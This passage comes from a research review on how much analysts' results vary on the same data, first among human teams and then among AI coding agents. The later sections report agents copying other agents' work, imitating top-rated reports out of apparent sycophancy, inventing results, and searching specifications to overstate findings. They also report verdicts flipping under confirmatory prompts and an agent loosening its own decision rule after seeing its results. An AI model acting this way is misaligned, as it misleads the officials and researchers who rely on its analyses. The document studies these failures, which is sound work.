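| Clients' share of trading volume | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Trading costs, client orders | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Market orders as a share of client orders | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
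| Clients' gross trading revenue | 11.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

For market efficiency, the revisions also brought teams closer to agreement that it had declined. The middle half of the estimates ran from −4.4 to +0.3 at stage 2 and from −2.8 to −0.2 at stage 4, when it was entirely negative. Some teams still disagreed about direction in the final reports. Even by a strict standard that allows for the number of tests, 31 teams found a statistically significant decline and four found a significant rise.

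The teams' own standard errors shrank even faster, from a median of 2.5 points at the start to 0.5 at the end. On the common scale, the nonstandard error for market efficiency was about twice the standard error in the first reports and almost four times in the last. Although the teams had moved closer together, a reader who relied on one team's stated uncertainty would have underestimated their disagreement by a larger factor than before.

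Convergence also doesn't prove accuracy, because teams may have moved towards methods that the reviewers preferred rather than corrected mistakes. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which reflects the more extreme results, narrowed most, which suggests that at least some of the convergence came from correcting mistakes. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that in an AI version of the experiment, peer review by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged.

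Results varied less among papers that were easier to reproduce and among those that reviewers rated higher. An improvement of one standard deviation in reproducibility was associated with a 25 per cent smaller nonstandard error, and the same improvement in reviewers' ratings with a 33 per cent smaller one. Stronger academic credentials made almost no difference, as in the football and immigration studies. A government that wants a typical answer would do better to have other experts check the analysis than to hire the most distinguished team.

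The researchers underestimated how much their results would differ. They were offered a reward for accurately predicting the standard deviation of the estimates, but their guesses were 72 per cent too low on average. Outliers such as the 74,491 per cent estimate, which few people would predict, widen that gap. For clients' share of trading volume, where results were less extreme, the guesses were only 9 per cent too low, a difference that could be due to chance.

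### Which instructions narrowed the results

Peer feedback comes after teams have done their analysis, whereas Huntington-Klein and colleagues gave their 146 teams of economists stricter instructions beforehand. As the football section described, prescribing a research design widened the spread of results, and only pre-cleaned data narrowed it.

Giving teams prepared data cut the interquartile range by 40 per cent compared with the previous stage and by 23 per cent compared with the start. Before running any statistics, an analyst has to decide whom to include, how to treat missing answers and how to code each variable. These steps are easy to overlook because they seem clerical, and published articles often cover them in a sentence or two. A finished dataset removes these decisions, whereas a written instruction about the design leaves them to each team and adds something the team could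 misread.

Giving every team the same cleaned data reduces disagreement by imposing one person's choices on everyone. If that person made a mistake, all 146 teams would inherit it and agree more closely on a wrong answer. The drop in disagreement shows how much of it came from data preparation, but not whether the shared data were prepared in the best way.

The finance results also suggest that teams agree more when the question is more concrete. Measuring clients' share of trading volume is almost a matter of counting, because each record shows whether the trade was for a client. The nonstandard error for that question at stage 2 was 1.7 points, compared with 4.7 for market efficiency, an abstract idea that each team had to turn into a number. The six hypotheses differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a staged experiment.

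### The same conclusion with a different number

Organisers of many-analyst studies tend to choose contested questions, which may make research look more fragile than it usually is. Aczel and colleagues' reanalysis of 100 published studies is a better guide to ordinary findings. In it, 74 per cent of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34 per cent produced the same result.

The two figures differ because they measure different things. The conclusion is whether the data support the original claim, which has a direction but no size. The result is the size of the effect, which Aczel and colleagues converted where possible to Cohen's d:

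d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

A result counted as the same if it was within 0.05 of the original. The median original effect was 0.43, so a reanalysis of a typical study had to fall between 0.38 and 0.48. A result of 0.30 would have counted as different, even though the analyst would still have concluded that the effect was real.

A tolerance of 0.05 is strict, but widening it to 0.20 raises the share of matching results only to 57 per cent. The remaining 43 per cent differed from the original by more than 0.20, nearly half the size of a typical effect. The conversion to Cohen's d may have created some of these differences, since it rests on assumptions that do not hold for every method. The percentages for both tolerances cover only 396 of the 504 reanalyses, because the rest had no effect size that Aczel and colleagues could compare with the original.

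The new estimates were also generally smaller, with a median of 0.35. The original authors may have leaned towards larger effects, or the reanalysts towards smaller ones. Larger samples did not make results easier to match, which fits the idea that disagreement between analysts is separate from sampling error.

In 5 of 95 studies, every reanalysis fell within the narrow tolerance. In 34 of 100, all the analysts agreed with the original conclusion; the match with the other 34 per cent is a coincidence. These counts may exaggerate the disagreement, because one dissenter among five is enough to break unanimity. In 80 of the 100 studies, more than half of the analysts supported the original claim. The sample probably makes published research look slightly more reliable than it is, because the organisers left out studies whose data they could not obtain or whose results they had tried and failed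 to reproduce.

The 74 per cent figure is somewhat reassuring if a ministry only wants to know whether tutoring helps pupils. But to decide whether tutoring helps enough to justify its cost, the ministry needs to know the size of the effect, and a second analyst would often have given it a noticeably different estimate.

### Applying the human results to AI advice

Researchers can apply the nonstandard error to language models with little change, by reporting the interquartile range of a model's estimates beside the ordinary standard error. When the answer is an option instead of a number, they can report the flip rate. In the immigration study, the flip rate for pairs of conclusions was 55 per cent.

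The human results provide a baseline for comparing answers from different models, because each human estimate came from a different team. Repeated runs of one model are more like asking the same team again after it has forgotten its first answer, which none of these projects did. A model whose runs vary less than the estimates of 164 finance teams is therefore not necessarily more reliable than a finance researcher, who might also be quite consistent from one week to the next. A single unreviewed chatbot answer should be compared with the finance teams' first reports, which had a nonstandard error of 6.7 points on market efficiency, rather than with their results after months of revision, when the error had fallen to 2.6.

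All these baselines concern estimates and the conclusions analysts drew from them. Advice also requires deciding what to do, which involves costs, values and political judgement. Experts given identical estimates might still recommend different policies, so an AI model's recommendations could vary widely even if its estimates did not.

Supplying prepared data brought the economists' results closer together, but naming a method did not. An official who wants more consistent answers from a model should probably define the outcome, say which cases count and attach the figures to use before considering which statistical technique to request. The official should also ask someone else to check those figures, because any error in them will affect every run.

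## AI agents given the same data and the same instructions

Researchers have repeated the many-analyst design with language models in place of the teams. In the simplest version, a model writes a script and someone else runs it. In the fuller version, the model is an agent that opens the files, runs its own code, reads the results and decides what to do next.

### Public appointments in New Brunswick

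Cui and Alexander used the simple version. Their data were 3,718 appointments to public bodies in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, in one file for each year from 2013 to 2024. They asked for five steps, in the words a manager might use with a junior analyst:

1. Combine the 12 files.
2. Mark an appointment as a reappointment if the same person has already appeared in the same position at the same organisation.
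3. Calculate the share of reappointments for each organisation in each year.
4. Estimate how that share varies with the number of appointments.
5. Draw a chart.

Step 4 fits the line

reappointment rate = a + b × number of appointments

where a positive slope b means that reappointments are more common where an organisation makes more appointments. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attempted the task at four temperature settings, either from a single prompt or from five prompts in sequence, with ten runs of each combination. That makes 6 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 480 attempts, although the 80 by GPT-5-mini all ran at its default temperature.

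The slopes fell into distinct clusters, some positive and some negative. The differences came mostly from data preparation, where the prompts left small decisions open. Sorting mattered because step 2 depends on which of several matching records comes first. Suppose two records match and the original data already flag one as a reappointment. The script counts two reappointments if the flagged record comes first, because it keeps that flag and adds one to the second record, but only one if the flagged record comes second. Missing values mattered because 1.5 per cent of the records name no organisation, and a script could drop them or treat them as an organisation of their own. Some scripts also left out files or read the years differently. Pre-cleaned data would have removed most of these decisions, as they did for the 146 teams of economists.

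The effect on the conclusion was modest. Most runs, like the human benchmark analysis, gave a slope close to zero relative to its standard error, and such a slope can change sign without meaning much. None of the five-prompt runs produced a statistically significant slope, and only a few of the single-prompt settings did. Still, an official who received one of those few results would have read about a relationship that was absent from nearly every other run. Cui and Alexander's results varied even at temperature zero, and they recommend running any such analysis several times, with models from at least two companies.

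Two features of the design limit how well it measures the spread of estimates. A failed attempt gives no estimate, and some models failed often. Gemini Flash 3 completed every single-prompt attempt but none of the five-prompt ones, because it mishandled file paths. The models also had no access to their own output, so they could not detect a missing file.

### 150 Claude agents and one fund

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, ran 150 copies of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, 100 with the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with the more expensive Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, using seven billion rows of trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024. The design follows the human finance study, but the market and most of the hypotheses are different, so the spread in the agents'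 results is not directly comparable to the spread in the humans' results.

Every agent received the same two instruction files, ran at temperature 1 and wrote a report of 2,000 to 4,000 words along with its code. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents because, in trial runs, some had found and copied other agents' work. The experiment, including two later rounds of revision, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The human study took roughly 27 person-years, which Gao and Xiao value at $2.7 million. An organisation can therefore test how much AI analyses of its own data vary, at a cost of about $10 per agent.

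The agents reported their results in different units, so another AI agent read their code and converted the estimates to a yearly percentage change. The table shows the first-stage results as reported in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, a later paper by the same pair. The last column gives the share of the variance between agents that the most influential choice explains by itself.

| Yearly change in | Median (%) | Interquartile range (points) | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
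|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Keeping or dropping the sign | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or levels | 88% |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or levels | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

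All 150 agents found that the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices on offer, had narrowed. The instructions defined this measure, and the data contain both prices. The instructions did not specify how to measure trading volume or price impact (how far a trade moves the price), and the agents' estimates for these differed by more than ten points.

Agents sometimes disagreed even when the instructions defined the measure. The instructions described the realised spread, roughly the profit a dealer keeps on a trade, as a comparison between the trade price and the market price "some time after the trade". They did not say how long to wait or whether a large trade should count for more than a small one. The interquartile range of the agents' estimates was 5.28 points, and no single choice explained much of it.

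These differences were usually large compared with sampling error. The interquartile range across agents was between 0.6 and 15 times the typical agent's standard error, and more than three times for four of the six hypotheses. As with the finance teams, a ratio of 1.35 means that the choice of agent and sampling add equal uncertainty, so for those four hypotheses the choice of agent added more than twice as much uncertainty as sampling did.

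### Dollars or shares

When asked "Did daily trading volume change over time?", agents reached opposite answers depending on how they measured volume, which the question did not specify. Ninety agents measured the value of the shares traded and found growth of about 6.1 per cent a year. Sixty counted the shares and found a decline of about 4.6 per cent a year.

Both answers are right. Since

dollar volume = number of shares × price per share

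the growth rate of dollar volume is roughly the growth rate of share volume plus that of the price. SPY's price nearly tripled over the decade, which is enough to turn a fall of 4.6 per cent into a rise of 6.1. Investors traded fewer shares, but each one was worth more.

The 95 per cent in the table follows from the size of this gap. If a share p of agents gives one answer, the rest give another, and the answers are d apart, the split alone creates a variance of

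p(1 − p)d² = 0.6 × 0.4 × 10.7² ≈ 27.5

All the other differences between agents added only about 1.4. Agents that chose the same measure agreed closely, with an interquartile range of at most 0.25 points. In the immigration study, by contrast, more than a hundred recorded features explained only 5 per cent of the variance. AI agents that pick the same method seem to carry it out in much the same way, whereas human teams do not.

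Two agents picked at random would have disagreed about the direction of the trend 48 per cent of the time. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so someone reading a single report could not have detected this disagreement from its statistics. The median of 5.84 is also an unreliable summary, because it would have been about −4.6 if 16 more agents had counted shares.

More runs would show this problem but could not fix it, because the two groups were estimating different things. A regulator who wants to know whether investors are trading more has to specify whether to measure trading by the amount of money or the number of shares.

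### Differences between models

The choice of Claude model strongly affected which methods the agents used. To test market efficiency, 87 per cent of Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price change helps to predict the next. All 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio, the comparison of short and long intervals that many human teams had chosen. Both measures are standard. On three of the hypotheses, 64 to 88 per cent of Opus agents worked in logarithms, compared with 4 to 31 per cent of Sonnet agents. The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six hypotheses.

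*When AI Analysts Disagree* concludes that much of the spread lies between models rather than within them. For market efficiency, the evidence is weaker than the 87-to-0 split suggests, because the choice between the two measures explained only 16 per cent of the variance in the estimates. A choice within one of the measures, autocorrelation, mattered about as much. Agents that kept its sign found a median trend of −0.6 per cent a year, and those that looked only at its size found +1.6 per cent. Part of this disagreement may lie only in how the result is expressed. An autocorrelation that moves from −0.05 to −0.10 has fallen if the sign is kept and risen if it is dropped, but either way the market has moved further from a random walk.

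Gao and Xiao then gave the first-stage task to 36 agents running OpenAI's Codex models, of which 35 finished. Where the question was clear, the two companies' agents nearly agreed. The median trend in the quoted spread was −6.2 per cent a year for both, and the trend in volatility was +2.9 for Codex and +3.1 for Claude. But 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured trading volume in shares, and their interquartile range was 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for Claude. The one Codex agent that used dollars found growth of 5.8 per cent, close to the result of the Claude agents that also used dollars.

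Someone who ran only Codex would have seen 34 of 35 agents measure volume the same way and might have considered the question settled. Repeating a question to one model shows how much that model's answers vary, but it can miss a disagreement that a second model would reveal. Comparing the two models would also have missed the problem if both had usually measured volume in shares.

Such disagreement also occurs with non-financial data. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found on three datasets, including the football records, that independent AI runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether a hypothesis was supported, although the researchers also deliberately varied the instructions.

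### AI peer review

In the second stage, two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, rated each report and commented on its main weaknesses. In response, 42 per cent of the agents switched to a different measure, and 44 per cent moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point. But the interquartile range changed by less than 11 per cent on every hypothesis.

The changes largely cancelled out. On trading volume, 41 per cent of agents moved towards the overall median and 40 per cent moved away from it. Across all six hypotheses, 28 per cent of revisions went towards the median and 36 per cent away. This makes sense if the reviewers were criticising choices with no correct answer. One reviewer can fairly object that dollar volume rises with the price, and another that share volume ignores how much money changes hands. If both authors give way, their reports swap measures and the spread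 stays the same.

Human review narrowed the results more in the finance study, where the spread fell by almost half, but the human teams had three rounds of revision and the AI agents had only one at this point. Gao and Xiao also used simple prompts. A reviewer that checked code for mistakes, instead of commenting on the choice of method, might have reduced the spread further.

### Convergence by imitation

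In the third stage, each agent received the five highest-rated reports and revised its own again. The results of agents that used the same type of measure then moved much closer together. Within the types that converged, the interquartile range fell by 80 to 99 per cent.

Across all 150 agents, however, the spread for market efficiency widened, even though 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, the measure used in the top reports. The reports also introduced other options, which only some agents copied. For price impact, the overall spread narrowed because 99 per cent of agents ended up with the same type of measure.

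The best evidence that the agents were imitating comes from how they measured trading volume. Of those that had used dollars, 87 per cent switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If one measure were better, the agents should have moved mostly in one direction. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the switches and suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user appears to want.

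It is less clear that agents were imitating the reports on the other hypotheses, where an agent might have been persuaded by a good argument for the variance ratio. The prompt also encouraged copying, because it described the five reports as the highest rated and then asked for another revision. Human teams saw the five best papers at the same point in their study and may have copied from them too. No group of agents revised a second time without seeing the examples, but in the second stage, revision alone did not make the estimates converge.

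If ten separate runs of a model agree, that is some evidence that the model has a stable answer. If they all read the same model report first, their agreement may only reflect that report. Similarly, an official who pastes one chatbot's recommendation into another and asks for a second opinion probably loses much of the independence that makes a second opinion useful.

### GPT-5.2 and the 164 human teams

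Gao and Xiao had no human results for their own data. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave the original finance task to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and compared 158 runs with the 164 human teams.

The trading records are confidential, so the model never saw them. It received the human teams' instructions, a description of each column and a few sample lines, and wrote a script that the researchers' computer ran on the real data. If the script failed, the model got the error message and could try again, up to eight times. The human study had been public for years, so the model might have learned from it. When Huang and colleagues gave it the first halves of several paragraphs from that study, it could not reproduce the rest. If it still knew something of the study, that would probably have made its methods more like the human teams' methods.

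The human figures below are from the teams' first reports, before any feedback.

| Yearly change in | Human median (%) | AI median (%) | Human interquartile range | AI interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Trading costs, all orders | 0.0 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Trading costs, client orders | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
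| Market orders as a share of client orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Clients' gross trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 |

Huang and colleagues describe the AI results as markedly less dispersed than the human ones. Measured by the interquartile range, that is true of only three of the six hypotheses. The spread was the same on one, and the AI runs varied more on the other two. The description fits extreme results better. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles was smaller for the AI runs on five hypotheses. On market efficiency, it was 7.5 points for the AI runs and 27.3 for the human results. The largest AI estimate on that hypothesis was a rise of 213 per cent a year, which is implausible but far below the human maximum of 74,491 per cent.

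The exception is the share of client orders that were market orders (orders to trade immediately at the best available price). Measuring it is close to counting, and the human teams mostly agreed. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the AI estimates were 120 points apart, against 2.5 for the humans. When Huang and colleagues recalculated each estimate from a list of the main choices in its script, the AI gap shrank to 0.5, so something outside that list must have caused the spread. One candidate is the column that identifies market orders, which is blank before November 2009. A script that counted those blanks as zeros would find an enormous increase in the share. The agents might have noticed the blanks if they had been able to look at the data.

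James O'Donovan, who discussed the paper at a conference in Singapore, objected to comparing repeated runs of one model with many different researchers. In his slides on *AI "Errors"* (O'Donovan, 2026), he said the closer human parallel is a judge who passes different sentences on different days. Huang and colleagues tried three other models and found similar methods, but all three came from OpenAI. A mix of models from different companies could well have produced a wider spread, given how differently Sonnet and Opus behaved. The interquartile ranges in the table therefore cannot show that AI analysis in general is more consistent than human analysis.

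### Where the agents' methods were narrower

The clearest contrast with human teams is in the methods. These are the choices for market efficiency:

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a trend line | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Use daily data | 32% | 1% |
| Remove or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Leave out trades near the open or close | 24% | 0% |
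| Leave out certain days | 16% | 1% |
| Measure efficiency by the variance ratio | 63% | 71% |

All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents also fitted trend lines, so none of the 308 AI analyses in the two experiments averaged relative changes, the method most human teams chose. Gao and Xiao suggest that their instructions, which asked for an average yearly change, may have favoured a trend line. The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the human teams received almost the same instructions.

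On some choices, the agents varied at least as much as the human teams. GPT-5.2 agents chose between the two efficiency measures in about the same proportions as the human teams. When calculating clients' share of trading volume, they split almost evenly between measuring volume in euros and in contracts, while 70 per cent of human teams used contracts.

Some of the narrowness may also come from how Huang and colleagues set up and recorded the runs. Their prompt told the model to process the files month by month and to write efficient code. This could have steered it away from daily data, and 82 per cent of the runs did use monthly figures for clients' share of volume. A second copy of GPT-5.2 classified each script, choosing only from options listed in the human study. Any method that no human team had thought of was recorded as the nearest human one, so the procedure can detect only methods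 that humans used and the AI runs missed.

A narrower range of methods can be better. The AI runs did not average daily relative changes, the error behind many of the most extreme human estimates. Huang and colleagues call any systematic departure from the human results an "AI error", but they accept that this one is an improvement. In a post with the same title, Menkveld (2026) concedes that treating the human results as the gold standard "can be debated". O'Donovan would reserve "error" for definite mistakes, such as faulty code or wrong units, and call defensible differences "divergences".

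Always leaving outliers alone is harder to defend. About a third of the human teams thought the data needed some treatment, and someone who ran GPT-5.2 158 times would never have seen what difference that treatment made. O'Donovan proposes prompts that ask for several plausible approaches or require the agent to discuss outliers and the frequency of the data. Comparing runs that use these prompts with the original runs would help show how much of the narrowness comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

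## AI agents given the same data and different instructions

The agents in the previous section disagreed even though they all had the same instructions. Other researchers have varied the instructions, usually by giving each agent a persona. This lets them assign opinions at random, which was not possible with the human immigration teams.

### Five personas and three hypotheses

The largest of these experiments, in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested three hypotheses: that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their declared ideology. The data came, respectively, from the original football study, a randomised trial and American election surveys. Each agent ran on one of four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. It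 received an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, chose its own method, and had to report whether the data supported the hypothesis.

Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 runs, divided among five personas. An AI auditor then checked every run.

| Persona | What the prompt told the agent | Runs the audit excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing about the hypothesis | 23% |
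| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and a journal article depends on it | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and present the most supportive defensible analysis | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, but maximise the evidence by any means and keep quiet about it | 57% |

Besides describing an attitude, the last two prompts tell the agent to try many subgroups, transformations and types of model, not to correct for the number of attempts, and to use one-sided tests. A one-sided test halves the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) when the result is in the expected direction, so a p-value of 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, becomes 0.04 and passes.

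The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. All four models moved in the same direction. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect, and the p-values from those runs were hard to tell apart from those of the neutral runs. The positive persona changed what the agent was supposed to believe, but still told it to follow sound practice.

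### What the audit removed and what it left

The auditor was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analyst models. It read the full record of each run, including code and intermediate output, and passed 3,303 runs, or 67 per cent. It excluded runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Exclusions rose under the confirmation-seeking prompts because agents more often searched through specifications and overstated their findings. From the standard prompt to the most aggressive one, the exclusion rate rose from 5 to 48 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and from 29 to 84 per cent for Qwen3 Coder.

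The audit narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. Even among runs instructed to maximise the evidence by any means, 43 per cent passed. An auditor can check that an analysis uses an accepted method and that the reported numbers match the output. If an analysis meets both standards, it is harder to object that the agent tried 50 analyses and reported the most favourable one.

Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far to trust an AI auditor. In just under 1 per cent of runs, the agent got the direction of its own result backwards, and the auditor did not reliably detect this. A simple comparison of signs corrected these errors.

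Agents disagreed less when their instructions about method were more detailed. When they were given the documented method of one human team from the football study, and were allowed to depart from it where they saw reason to, their estimates clustered around that team's original result.

### Opposed personas on immigration

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether a belief alone could steer an AI agent. For one of its four questions, whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, agents analyzed the same international survey as the 73 human teams. The anti-immigration persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought the evidence generally showed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The pro-immigration persona held the opposite views. Both prompts ended with the same request for a rigorous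 analysis, and neither asked for a particular result.

Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked as follows:

1. It fitted ten statistical models and looked at the results.
2. It explained what it would change and fitted ten more, until it had completed ten rounds and 100 models.
3. It picked one of the 100 as its main finding.

The agents, 20 per persona, estimated how much support for welfare changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The two camps' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 among human teams, so the agents reproduced 72 per cent of the human difference (calculated before rounding). A result counts as statistically significant when its z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is beyond about 2 in either direction. The camps' average z-statistics were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human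 teams.

The 72 per cent is a rough figure because the human benchmark is weak. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by whether they expected the hypothesis to be true, whereas Borjas and Breznau had sorted them by their views on immigration law. It is also disputed whether ideology influenced the human results at all. That dispute doesn't affect the result for the agents, because the researchers assigned the personas themselves. When they shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroys any real relationship, the camps still differed by 0.8 points. Analytical choices alone can therefore create a gap even when the data contain no real relationship.

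The same thing happened with the other three questions, which were about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. It also happened when the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and when they all had to estimate the same quantity.

### How the gap opened

In the first round, the two camps' results were almost identical. The gap grew as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next, and again when they picked a main finding.

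Simple statistical models tended to produce small negative estimates of immigration's effect on support for both personas. In its notes, an anti-immigration agent recorded these as a consistent sign that immigration lowers support. A pro-immigration agent with essentially the same numbers wrote that they probably reflected other differences between countries, and added controls for those differences. Adding controls is reasonable, but the agent did so because it doubted the result, and an agent whose persona favored the result had less reason to add them.

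The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Statistical models tended to give negative estimates when they used the stock of immigrants and positive estimates when they used the flow. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had about twice the odds of using the flow.

Reviewers mostly accepted the final analyses. GPT-5.4, acting as a reviewer, passed 137 of the 160 analyses across all four questions, with no significant difference between opposed personas. Three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics each judged a sample of 40, and a majority of the three passed 31 of them. These pass rates somewhat overstate the quality of the agents' original work, because another AI agent had already repaired statistical errors. The human reviewers also agreed with one another only weakly.

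The reviewers also saw only a summary of the chosen model, about as much as they would learn from a published article. The auditor in the five-persona experiment could read the whole search, and it rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs. Those runs had cruder instructions, so the two rejection rates are not directly comparable, but a reviewer who never sees the 99 discarded models cannot judge how the agent chose the one it kept.

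### An opinion that left the estimates unchanged

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same immigration question to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. In one condition, the prompt opened with a sentence describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favours tougher immigration laws. Each agent ran 20 times with this sentence and 20 times without it.

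The average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 standard deviations without the sentence to −0.007 with it for both agents. The number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the stated opinion changed the agents' methods but not their results. Claude Code included more countries and used simpler models, while Codex added controls for country and year and used more survey rounds. But none of these changes was statistically detectable on its own, so some or all of them may be ordinary variation between runs.

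The finding on verdicts is also uncertain. The share in favour rose from 2 to 5 out of 20, or 15 percentage points, and the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −8 to +38 points. The results are consistent both with an opinion having no effect on Claude Code's verdicts and with it tripling the share in favour.

### Why the two immigration studies disagree

The two studies used the same survey, the same number of runs per condition, and instructions that stated an opinion without asking for a particular result. Their designs differed in most other respects.

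| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | One sentence at the start |
| Comparison | Pro-immigration against anti-immigration | Anti-immigration against no stated opinion |
| Main models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Plan | Revised after each set of results | Written before any results |
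| Estimate compared | The one model the agent picked out of 100 | The average of every model in the run |
| Verdict | None | Support, lack of support or not testable |

The choice of comparison partly explains the disagreement. If two opposed personas shift results by the same amount in opposite directions, the distance between them is twice the distance from either to neutral. Sample size does not explain the disagreement, since Miao and colleagues found a clear gap with 20 runs per persona.

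The order of work probably matters more. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to write a plan before running anything, follow it exactly, cover all six survey questions and not tune the results. They also told them that an earlier study had found no general effect. These agents had little opportunity to react to a disappointing estimate and did not have to choose a preferred one. In the other study, the camps nearly agreed in the first round, before the agents had seen any results, even though the prompt had already given them a strongly worded opinion and reminded them of it. The opinion seems to have influenced the agents mainly by changing how they reacted to their results.

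The effect of a persona also depends on the model. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment with three models. With Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original experiment, 59 per cent of the final estimates that passed review were statistically significant in the direction of the persona's opinion, compared with none for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. All three models had the same personas, reminders and number of attempts (100), so the opportunity to search and select did not by itself produce the difference between them.

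While preparing this replication, Gunsilius and colleagues found that the data file released with the original study assigned some respondents to the wrong country and mislabelled some survey questions. They rebuilt the file and got much the same results from both versions, so these errors do not explain the persona effect.

How much of Alizadeh and colleagues' null result comes from the design and how much from the models is unclear. Separating the two would require both running Sonnet 4.6 with a plan fixed in advance and running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 through ten rounds of search. None of the three studies did either. Why the persona did not affect the newer models is also unclear. Their developers may have trained them to resist this kind of influence, or the models may have recognised a well-known dataset and become more careful.

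### The estimate and the verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues separate the choices of data, measures and models that lead to estimates from the verdict on whether those estimates support the hypothesis. Most studies of AI agents treat these two parts of an analysis as one. An instruction can affect either part without affecting the other.

A third prompt told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy.

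| | Significant negative estimates | Runs concluding "support" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral prompt | 19% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory prompt | 26% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral prompt | 23% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory prompt | 25% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates rose only slightly, which could be due to chance, but its verdicts almost completely reversed. The instruction would have seemed to fail if someone had compared only the estimates, and anyone who read only the conclusions would have thought the evidence for the hypothesis was strong. Codex's estimates and verdicts hardly changed, so this weakness does not affect all agents equally.

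Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support for the hypothesis, such as a significant negative effect on at least four of the six survey questions. With the confirmatory prompt, only 8 did, and most of the runs without a rule concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

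Their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs that had a rule concluded in favour of the hypothesis. With the confirmatory prompt, 18 of the 20 runs did. Only 12 of those 20 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must also have supported the hypothesis. Some of these rules were probably easier to satisfy, since only two runs used strict counting rules like the one above, down from six with the neutral prompt. One agent introduced a looser rule after seeing its results, because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the direction the hypothesis predicted. A rule that the agent writes for itself offers limited protection, because the instruction that biases the verdict can also bias the rule.

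A written rule still makes the problem easier to spot. If a report states that support requires four significant results out of six, a reader can check whether at least four were significant.

### When an official's question hints at the answer

Officials rarely tell a chatbot to maximise the evidence by any means, but they often reveal what they hope to hear. A question about immigration and pensions might be phrased in any of these ways:

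- "Does immigration weaken public support for pensions?"
- "I believe immigration weakens public support for pensions. Is that right?"
- "Find the best evidence that immigration weakens public support for pensions."

The second version resembles the positive persona, which had little effect in the five-persona experiment. In the immigration studies, the effect of a stated opinion ranged from large to undetectable, depending on the model and how much searching the agent did. How firmly the user states the opinion also seems to matter. *SWAY* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models from several companies, found that most models agreed more with users who presented a claim as probable than as possible. Expressing still more certainty had less consistent effects.

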